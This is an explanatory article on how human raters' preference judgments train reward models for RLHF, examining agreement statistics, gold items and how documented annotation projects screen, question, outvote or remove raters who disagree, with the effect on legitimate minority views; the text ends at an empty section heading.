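# Questioning Raters Who Disagree: Justification Demands and Conformity Pressure in Human Feedback for AI

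## How do human ratings train a reward model, and what does it mean to question only those who disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though a formula for a helpful answer is hard to write down. Developers pay raters (also called annotators or labelers) to make these choices. They then train a second model, called a reward model, on the choices and use it to score the first model's output. The raters who contribute to one dataset form a rater pool.

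The method began with simulated robots and Atari games and later spread to language models. People still do this work on a large scale. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. Cox (2026) also reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that some of them read real users' prompts.

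### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a blood test result in plain words. The language model produces two responses, A and B. A rater marks A as better, and the developer stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected responses. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give A a higher number than B. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score well.

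*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. The last stage of training used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the responses in place of the raters. Any bias in the ratings can therefore spread to answers that no rater read.

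The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%; by 2, 88%; by 3, 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if four raters in five prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is about 1.39.

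During training, each rating adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.13 for a rating that favours A and 2.13 for one that favours B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty, so a rating for B narrows the gap. Ratings for B therefore help determine how far A should score above B, even when A still scores higher.

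As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the formula assumes that each response has a hidden value, which the rater perceives with some random error. If all raters share one score per response, the formula can explain disagreement only as error, so a rater who prefers B for a good reason looks the same as one who made a mistake. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a less restrictive model in which each rater has a separate reward function. Few users of the formula take the single score literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends it as a convenient approximation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the pooled score reflects a rule for combining raters, not a neutral "human preference".

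### Why developers check their raters

Some raters cheat and some stop paying attention. According to Cox, several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes similar problems in a programme that the data company Scale AI ran to train Google's systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and text from GPT models, and often still got paid. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they took to be AI-written. A rater's click on "A" leaves none of the stylistic traces that free text does.

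A developer could catch such raters by marking their answers if the task were arithmetic, but most rating tasks have no answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree. A developer also cannot judge one rater by the quality of the finished model, because the model's training data come from many sources. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes both points.

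Agreement with other people is the easier substitute, and it has a sound statistical basis. In one of Liu and colleagues' models, a rater either pays attention or picks at random. If 80% of attentive raters would prefer the same response on each comparison, an attentive rater sides with the majority about 80% of the time and a random one about 50%. That difference is easy to detect over a hundred such comparisons, but not on a single one. When attentive raters are evenly split, agreement can't distinguish them from random ones at all.

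Questioning only the raters who disagree can also miss those who cheat. Raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will probably agree with one another fairly closely. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, nearly a third said one warning sign was that different workers' answers were too similar.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and gold items

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% for the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data. That sounds high until one remembers that two people flipping coins over A and B would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

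kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify the same 20 fetal heart rate recordings.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
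|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Doctors A and C agree on 17 of the 20 recordings (6 abnormal and 11 normal), a raw agreement of 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each answered at random but kept to his or her usual rate of "abnormal", 30% for A and 45% for C. Both would answer "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, which add up to about 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69. With chance agreement set at one half, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45.

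Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. If two raters each flag five of the same 100 outputs as harmful, with no overlap, their raw agreement is 90% but their kappa is slightly below zero. For more than two raters, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha.

None of these statistics shows who is right. A and C disagree on three recordings. To single out either one as the deviant, a developer needs a reference answer, against which each rating counts as agreeing or dissenting.

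A developer can write reference answers in advance for a set of test questions, called gold items, and mix them in with the ordinary work. Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for gold items. The items should look like the other questions, so that raters do not spot them. Their answers should also be close to certain, because on a question that splits people evenly, a wrong answer could come from a careful rater or from one answering at random. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared realistic gold items with obvious ones such as "Please select the first option". Raters who missed a gold item also did worse on the ordinary questions, and the difference was larger with the realistic items.

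Gold items that meet the certainty requirement test attention and basic competence without penalizing raters for unusual views on contested questions. But if a developer presets an answer to a question on which careful people differ, a rater can fail the test just for disagreeing with that answer.

### Asking only the dissenter

In a hypothetical case, five raters are asked whether a chatbot's answer about bringing back conscription is balanced. Four mark it as balanced. The fifth marks it as slanted because it sets out the military case at length and gives conscientious objection half a sentence. The rating platform compares every rating with the majority and flags the fifth. A reviewer writes only to that rater to ask for an explanation, and the other four go on to the next task.

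One of the four raters who agreed may have clicked without reading, and nobody will find out because none of them was asked to explain. The fifth rater has to spend time, possibly unpaid, defending their judgment in writing, and now knows that it differed from the others'.

This is an asymmetric justification burden, a rule or practice that requires raters to explain themselves only when they disagree. Here it arises from a disagreement-triggered audit, a review that starts because a rating differs from the reference answer. Such an audit does not have to impose the burden. A reviewer could reread the chatbot's answer without contacting anyone, or the platform could ask all five raters, or one chosen at random, for a reason.

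"Asymmetric justification burden" describes a practice, not an established effect. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some raters in a feedback pool to explain only their disagreements and others to explain every rating. For now, the effect of this burden on ratings can only be inferred from research in other settings.

Whether it does harm depends partly on whether the fifth rating was a mistake or a legitimate minority judgment. A dissenting rating is any rating that differs from the reference answer. It is a legitimate minority judgment if it follows the instructions and reflects a considered view rather than a mistake or carelessness. Such judgments appear in real data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of online posts for which raters chose labels and highlighted the words that justified them. Some pairs of raters highlighted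 exactly the same words but chose different labels, which is hard to explain by inattentive reading. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, so a rating may not reflect a considered view, whether it dissents or agrees.

### Whose answer is the reference?

In the conscription case, the reference answer came from the rater's peers, but it can also come from the researchers who run the project. If one researcher's label is the standard, all five raters can be dissenters. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early language-model project in which raters chose among four options. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. A later team working on summaries trained its raters closely and gave them feedback. Its researchers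 agreed with the raters 77% of the time and with one another only 73% of the time, so a rater who disagreed with one researcher had often given an answer that another researcher would have given.

The third possible source is an AI model. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find candidate gold items, picking the comparisons on which its prediction was furthest from 50%. On most of six datasets, the model matched the human choice in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) find a broader shift from people producing labels to people checking machine-produced ones. They also describe AI models taking over audits. When the reference answer comes from an AI model, a rater can disagree with it while agreeing with every other human in the pool.

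### Two ways for a dissenting judgment to disappear

The fifth rater may decide that arguing is not worth it and answer the next political question as the others probably will. This is switching, in which a rater reports the expected consensus instead of their own judgment. Munir and colleagues describe it among workers in the Global South, who set aside their own views under the threat of non-payment and guess "what the requester wants". The paper cites three earlier studies for this but gives no figure for how common it is.

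Developers remove disagreement by dropping the dissenting rating, or by dropping the rater and with that person every later rating. Majority voting is a mild and very common form of removal, since it replaces five ratings with the single label "balanced". *The Consensus Trap* also argues that agreement statistics encourage removal, because the surest way to get a high score is to eliminate the people who diverge. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), which builds a dataset of commonsense judgments about duration, used this kind of filtering. The researchers collected five human ratings per task, estimated each worker's competence with a statistical model, filtered out responses they considered unreliable, and repeated this on each batch until Krippendorff's alpha reached at least 0.6. The final average was 0.68. Some of what they discarded was surely careless work, but the stopping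 rule depends only on agreement, and a considered minority view lowers alpha just as a random click does. For this reason, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) advises against filtering raters by whether they disagree.

Removal changes the four-to-one split on the conscription answer to four to nothing, and anyone who kept the raw ratings can reverse it. Switching changes the split to five to nothing and cannot be reversed this way, because the fifth rater's view never entered the data. The suppression rate is the share of legitimate minority judgments that raters report as agreement with the reference answer. It counts only switching, and a developer cannot calculate it from the finished dataset. The developer can see that agreement has improved. Six of the ten possible pairs among the five raters agreed at the start, and every remaining pair agrees after either removal or switching.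 Raw agreement therefore rises from 60% to 100%, even though no one has read the chatbot's answer more carefully.

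## What do documented annotation pipelines do when a rater disagrees?

Published accounts of annotation projects describe many ways of dealing with a rater who disagrees, from rejecting an applicant to deleting a finished rating. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) surveys how researchers in natural language processing reported their annotation work between 2018 and 2025. It sorts their methods of settling disagreements into categories, including majority votes, votes weighted by reliability, a third annotator, an expert's ruling, discussion, and keeping every answer as a distribution. It separately records whether a project discarded annotations or dropped annotators. It has no category for requiring the dissenter to explain, so it cannot show how common that practice is.

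Some of the best-documented projects collected ratings to train reward models. Others labelled text for ordinary classifiers or for tests of AI models, so they are evidence only of what annotators commonly face.

### Screening raters before they start

OpenAI set an early pattern in 2020, when it trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. It found raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and gave them paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs of summaries, OpenAI immediately told raters which one the researchers had chosen and why. It then kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A rater with unusual ideas about what makes a good summary could lose the job at this point, or learn which answers the researchers preferred and start giving them.

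For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested applicants on more contested material. Applicants had to rank model outputs and flag sensitive text, which Ouyang and colleagues define as anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental content. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. They aimed for 75% agreement on each task, and for a score of 6 out of 7 on the answers applicants wrote to delicate prompts.

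These were soft cutoffs, and the team made the final choice subjectively. It also asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it wanted a group that could recognize sensitive speech in many areas. The process therefore selected for both agreement with the researchers and breadth of background.

OpenAI changed its standard during the project. While raters were producing the training data, it told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. A rater who marked down a helpful but false answer would have been following the instructions only in the final evaluations.

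Meta's 2023 screening for Llama 2 was longer and stricter. Applicants first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and passed if they matched the preferences Meta had already collected from its own team on more than 26. The fourth asked them to write responses to at least six prompts.

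The third test required applicants to match the Meta team's answers on 27 of 31 questions, or about 87%. If an applicant has the same chance of matching on every question, one who would agree with the team 90% of the time in the long run passes about four times in five, while one who would agree 80% of the time passes less than one time in four. Both may be careful readers with somewhat different standards. A low grammar score is easier to interpret, since it has little to do with values.

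Later projects kept this kind of entrance test. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a consortium of Polish research institutions built a family of language models and a preference dataset to train them. New annotators rated and ranked 100 examples that experts had already labeled. They received individual reports and attended group debriefings, and could start work only if their agreement with the experts met the project's threshold.

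The consortium also reserved controversial and toxic prompts for specially trained annotators at one member institute, NASK, and gave outside contractors only neutral prompts. It did this to protect the contractors' wellbeing and because the work needed legal and ethical expertise. As a result, the questions most likely to divide people went to annotators from a single institute.

### Showing raters their disagreements and discussing them

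Once OpenAI's summary project was running, most comparisons went to a single rater, so there was usually no second rating to disagree with. To measure agreement, OpenAI drew 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. It treated the results as "crude measures of quality" and showed raters cases of disagreement to help them improve. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room and during office hours, and researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with them in one-on-one video calls. OpenAI kept good raters for the whole project and fired the lowest performers, but it still trained each new reward model on all the ratings collected so far.

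A call like this can help a rater who has misread the instructions or noticed something the researchers missed. OpenAI paid by the hour, so a slow or difficult comparison did not reduce anyone's pay. But the researcher on the call belonged to the team that decided whom to fire. OpenAI's description does not cover whether raters who agreed ever had such calls, or how often researchers changed their minds after one.

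The researchers themselves agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. They may have caught errors, settled on a common reading of the instructions or given way to a colleague, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

OpenAI also monitored the rater pool's standards without singling anyone out. Most batches included some comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an early model. A change over time in the share of raters preferring the human summaries would have indicated that the pool's standards were changing, but the share stayed roughly constant.

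In *PsyGUARD* (2024), a project on detecting suicide risk in psychological counselling, three annotators labelled each item. If at least two agreed, their label stood. If all three labels differed, there was no majority, and all three annotators were equally required to discuss the item.

A second rule applied to whole batches. The team calculated Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for three or more raters, and returned any batch that scored below 0.6 to the annotators until it scored above 0.6. The annotators could satisfy this rule either by rereading the difficult cases more carefully or by moving towards the answers they expected from one another.

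In September 2025 the Guardian reported that pairs of contracted raters working on Google's AI products were supposed to settle differences between their ratings in consensus meetings. One worker told the newspaper that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Google responded that raters work for its suppliers and that their ratings are one of many aggregated data points it uses to measure how well its systems work. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

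This is one worker's testimony, with no figures on how often answers changed or who usually gave way. If it is accurate, some of those meetings produced switching, in which one rater gave in without being persuaded and their ratings matched as a result. The rule treats both raters the same, since both have to attend and both can be asked for reasons. In the worker's account, the pressure came from the other rater's personality. If Google's statement is right, the switching would damage its measurements of quality, not a reward model directly.

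Kocoń and colleagues describe the clearest demand for an explanation. Senior reviewers spot-checked every batch of PLLuM annotations for problems such as extreme values or criteria applied unevenly to similar examples. When they found "inconsistent or unjustified ratings", they gave the annotator feedback or asked for clarification, so annotators whose ratings looked normal did not have to explain them.

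This is close to an asymmetric justification burden, but reviewers made the request based on their impression of a rating, and there is nothing in the published rule about a majority or stored answer. Annotators could be questioned for contradicting their own earlier scores, even if everyone else agreed with them. When similar prompts received conflicting annotations, the reviewers also checked the guidelines for gaps and did not assume that the annotator was at fault.

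PLLuM's recruitment test required applicants to write short explanations for low ratings and for corrections. High ratings took less work, so hurried applicants had a reason to rate generously, regardless of what other applicants thought.

### Second opinions, pauses and retraining

A project can also send a disputed item to someone else without going back to the original raters. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) presents about 200,000 Bangla social media comments from the time of Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Over about eight months, fourteen undergraduates labelled them as positive, neutral or negative for research on sentiment classifiers. Two students labelled each comment independently, and the project accepted their label when they agreed, which happened for 78.4% of the comments. The other 21.6% went to a senior validator, who chose the final label or, in a few difficult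 cases, passed the comment to a panel of three.

The published procedure does not require either student to explain a label. With only two raters there is no majority, so neither is the dissenter. The project also kept both original labels and each student's stated confidence, so later users can recover the disagreement.

Only comments the two students labelled differently were reviewed, so if both misread the same sarcastic remark, their shared mistake went into the dataset. At the end, the project tested for such mistakes by having two validators who had taken no part in the earlier rulings relabel 2,000 comments from across the dataset without seeing the final labels. Their labels matched the final ones 94.2% of the time.

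The students faced stricter checks. Each had to reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 in a qualification round, and all 14 did, scoring between 0.66 and 0.81. Gold items then made up 2% of their work. Any student whose agreement fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on the relevant kinds of ambiguous comment and qualify again. The project also reviewed the affected batches and relabelled them where necessary.

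The guidelines covered sarcasm, emoji, religious expressions and political references, among other ambiguous cases. Students who retrain learn the project's answers. For sarcasm, this probably corrects real misreadings. That is less certain for political references, because whether a remark about a fallen government sounds hopeful or bitter may depend on the reader's politics.

Sometimes a pipeline discards an item when raters disagree. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), two native speakers of each language judged whether texts were inappropriate in terms of values. A third native speaker stepped in whenever the two differed on the overall conclusion or on any of the more detailed checks. If the judgments still couldn't be reconciled, the project discarded the text and replaced it. Neither speaker had to give up a view, but the dataset leaves out texts that speakers of the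 same language could not agree on, which are some of the most informative texts for a dataset about values.

The same project checked its annotators with texts that an earlier screening had marked as very likely to be inappropriate. These made up 10 of the 50 texts in each combination of language and category. The project considered the work in a language satisfactory if the annotators judged more than 95% of these texts inappropriate. This check could detect annotators who were too lenient, but not those who called everything inappropriate.

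### Outvoting and removing dissenters

*MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, had one of the harshest rules. One of its authors wrote reference labels, and two experts in Arabic reviewed them. In each round, the project mixed 100 texts with reference labels into the ordinary work. If an annotator matched the reference labels on fewer than 70 of them, the project discarded everything the annotator had submitted. An annotator could therefore lose all their labels by differing on 31 texts, even though some differences on a question such as whether a text is propaganda could be considered judgments rather than mistakes.

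Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed rules for removing ratings from reward-model data. Its dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, which suggests that about one in five needed the extra pair. Nvidia then kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely.

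Suppose three raters give a response 4, 4 and 1. The gap of 3 points brings in two more raters. If they give it 4 and 3, the three closest ratings are the 4s, and the 1 is dropped. If they both give it 1, the three closest ratings are the 1s, and the original 4s are dropped. So an isolated rating can survive if the new raters agree with it, but the rule can't preserve a split. If three people give a response 4 and two give it 0, the dataset records three 4s, although the average of all five ratings is 2.4.

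Scale AI put each rating through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. It also removed ratings by people it considered "untrusted" and by people who consistently had low agreement with others. Finally, Nvidia dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which even the three closest helpfulness ratings were more than 2 points apart. Altogether, Nvidia and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings they had collected.

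Agreement rose at each stage. Nvidia measured it with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after the changes to collection and the removal of outlying ratings, and 0.791 after the last filter. For coherence, it rose from 0.169 to 0.387 and then to 0.428.

Some of this was probably a real improvement in the ratings. Nvidia and Scale AI clarified the instructions, for example on whether coherence ratings should take account of earlier turns in the conversation. Wang and colleagues do not separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of dropping ratings. They acknowledge that raters can differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between reducing noise and losing data.

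A companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), shows the effect of filtering alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five raters compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Raters could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Kappa for the raw ratings was 0.489. The team then filtered the data without anyone rereading a response or changing a rating. Keeping the three closest ratings on each task, and dropping tasks where those three still spanned more than 2 points, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping tasks whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

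In one of the team's examples, a task has ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The team first drops the −3, because the other three ratings are the closest together. Those three still span 4 points, so the team drops the whole task. In another example, two people slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, which gives ratings of −1, −1 and 1. The average is −0.33, which rounds to zero. The team treated tasks that round to zero, 22% of the samples, as too uncertain to train on.

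As in the conscription example, dropping the outlying ratings raises agreement by itself. Agreement would rise even if five raters had chosen between A and B by flipping coins, because at least three of them would always match. Nvidia's raters were certainly doing better than chance, but the higher kappa is not evidence that the remaining ratings are more accurate.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same procedure on a larger scale, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Every rater had to justify each choice in one or two sentences, whether or not the others agreed. The team dropped tasks with large remaining disagreement because it suspected that they were "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. The filter removes both kinds of task, even though a missed detail is a reason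 to look at the task again and subjectivity is a reason to keep both answers.

The team removed a whole task from this dataset if even one rater marked neither response as valid.

The company that manages the raters may also influence their answers before any filtering. Raters managed by Scale AI often expressed firm preferences, while those managed by a second company, Translated, more often gave answers near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that Translated's raters may have worked on easier prompts, which produced smaller differences between the responses.

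Developers don't have to remove disagreement. OpenAI's summary team found that excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help its reward model. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) kept many disagreements in POLLUX, a benchmark for AI models that write in Russian. Experts scored each answer on a set of criteria, mostly from 0 to 2, and wrote a rationale for every score. In 15,300 cases, 9.6% of the total, only two experts had judged a criterion and they disagreed. The POLLUX team kept both scores and averaged them, after checking that leaving these cases out did not change the ranking of the models.

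POLLUX also used written comments in its entrance examination for annotators. If an answer did not match the expected one, a supervisor reviewed the annotator's comments. The supervisor could therefore consider a good reason for an unusual answer, which an agreement score alone would not capture.

### Which practices make the dissenter explain?

Most of these practices are forms of selection, in which a developer compares answers and chooses which applicants, ratings or tasks to keep without asking anyone to defend a judgment. An applicant who fails Meta's test loses influence on the data this way, as does a rater who falls outside Nvidia's closest three.

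Selecting raters by agreement can still lead them to switch their answers if they know or suspect that they will lose work for low agreement. OpenAI's raters had reason to suspect this, since the company had hired them partly for their agreement and showed them their disagreements. A filter can't change what raters report if it runs after they finish the work and they don't know about it.

Kocoń and colleagues' requests for clarification come closest to a justification burden. OpenAI's video calls may have imposed one too, depending on who had to do the explaining. Discussion in *PsyGUARD* and Google's consensus meetings placed the demand for justification on everyone involved. None of these projects describes the exact rule in the conscription example, where only the rater who disagrees with the majority receives a written request to justify the rating. That rule may be rare, or companies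 may leave it out because technical papers seldom include a reviewer's messages to raters.

Frontier developers now publish little about how they treat raters. OpenAI gave its cutoffs for InstructGPT in an appendix, and Meta did the same for Llama 2. By 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, most leading models came with no detailed information about their preference data. For Llama 3, Meta reported 10 million samples for fine-tuning and preference modelling but gave no further details. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data.

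No similarly detailed account seems to be public for the strongest models of 2026. The known rules come mainly from older OpenAI and Meta projects, Nvidia's open datasets and academic teams. Even Nvidia's account does not explain how Scale AI decided which raters were "untrusted".

The table lists the main rules by project. "Same demand" means that raters who agree have to do whatever raters who disagree have to do.

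| Project | Compared with | What triggers action | Same demand on raters who agree? | What happens to the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers and other raters | Low agreement, or disagreement on shared questions | Unclear for the video calls | Stays in the data, but the lowest performers lose their jobs |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Researchers | Agreement below about 75% in the entrance tests | Yes, all applicants take the tests | Rejected applicants contribute none |
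| Llama 2, 2023 | Meta's criteria and team | Agreement below 80%, or fewer than 27 matches out of 31 | Yes, all applicants take the tests | Rejected applicants contribute none |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | Other raters | Helpfulness scores more than 2 points apart, or consistently low agreement | Yes, nobody has to explain | Only the three closest ratings survive |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Other raters | Outlying ratings, or a wide spread among the closest three | Yes, everyone writes a reason | Outliers go, and sometimes the whole task |
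| PLLuM, Kocoń and colleagues | Expert labels, then reviewers' expectations | "Inconsistent or unjustified" ratings | No | Not stated |
| POLLUX, Martynov and colleagues | Other experts | No removal for a split between two experts | Yes, everyone writes a rationale | Both scores count towards the average |
| *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* | A second annotator and gold items | Any disagreement on a comment, or low agreement overall | Yes for disputed comments, but only low scorers retrain | A validator decides, and the original labels stay on record |
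| *PsyGUARD* | Two other annotators | Three different labels, or a batch with kappa below 0.6 | Yes, all three discuss or revise | The majority or agreed label replaces it |
| *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* | Another native speaker | Any inconsistency between the two | Yes, the rule treats both alike | A third speaker settles it, or the text goes |
| *MultiProSE* | Reference labels by one of the authors | A score below 70% | Yes, everyone labels the test texts | All of that annotator's labels go |
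| Google's consensus meetings, one worker's account | Another rater | Ratings that differ | Formally yes | One rater changes the answer |

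## When is a dissenting rating a mistake, and when is it a legitimate judgment?

Nvidia and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings they had collected for HelpSteer2. This removed part of what the dataset was supposed to record if many of those ratings were careful judgments, but not if they were mistakes. The objection to questioning dissenters therefore depends on how often they have a good reason to disagree.

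*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on disagreement in language data, separates mistakes from legitimate judgments by the reason behind a label. A label is an error if it has an invalid cause, such as sloppiness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. Other disagreement comes from ambiguous tasks and differing views, and better training won't remove it. Most datasets contain only the labels, so researchers have to infer the reasons.

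### Why raters disagree about chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two sets of paired chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs after restoring the ratings that Nvidia had filtered out. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

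The researchers read 100 pairs from each dataset on which raters disagreed and drew up ten categories of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has two reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
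| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

For some pairs of responses, a rater could prefer either one without seeming to make a mistake. In one underspecified task, a user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a server, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. In another pair, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and one response gives 356 words of advice while the other gives 53.

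Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement and rater error only a minority. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because its last row counts errors in the chatbots' responses, such as invented facts, rather than errors by raters. A rater may have missed an invented fact, which would be a mistake, or may have noticed it and thought it mattered less than the rest of the answer, which would not.

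The other rows could also include careless ratings. If someone clicks at random on a pair with one long and one short response, a researcher may later record the difference in length as the cause. Nobody asked the original raters why they chose as they did. The researchers also had some trouble agreeing on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6 when three of them independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset. The study shows that most divided pairs gave people a reasonable ground for disagreeing, but it can't show how many raters acted on it.

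Length is the most common cause of this disagreement in both datasets, and a preference for short answers is a legitimate minority judgment even though it has little to do with moral or political values. Disputes about safety and refusals are common in MultiPref but nearly absent from HelpSteer2, so how much a filter suppresses views about values depends heavily on the prompts.

### When the majority depends on who is asked

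In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening rated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as an answer, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 comparisons from another benchmark, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and outside experts chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

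A rater who dissents in one pool could therefore belong to the majority in another. But the 9.2% applies only to pairs on which each group was unanimous. These reversals make up about 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs in MultiPref. Some would occur even if experts and crowdworkers had exactly the same range of opinions, because two raters will sometimes agree with each other and disagree with two others who also agree.

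Jha reports that, across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time. A developer who used one expert's answer as the reference would class the other as a dissenter on about half the pairs.

The format of a rating task can create dissenters too. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged chatbot responses to prompts based on topics in Malaysian online discussions. Three participants judged the same three responses to each prompt. They could accept as many as they liked and gave a short written reason for each decision. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Keeping only the most popular response to those prompts would discard at least one other that most participants also accepted.

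The researchers illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone from Sabah might reasonably give the later date. If a task allows only one answer, a person who accepts both dates but picks 1963 will look like a dissenter despite not disagreeing with anyone.

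The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. More than one response had unanimous support on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly above the 18% or so expected by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, participants accepted one response because it treated a village proverb as a gentle invitation and not as an insult. Chua and colleagues chose such examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often people had reasons this good.

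### Ratings with no stable view behind them

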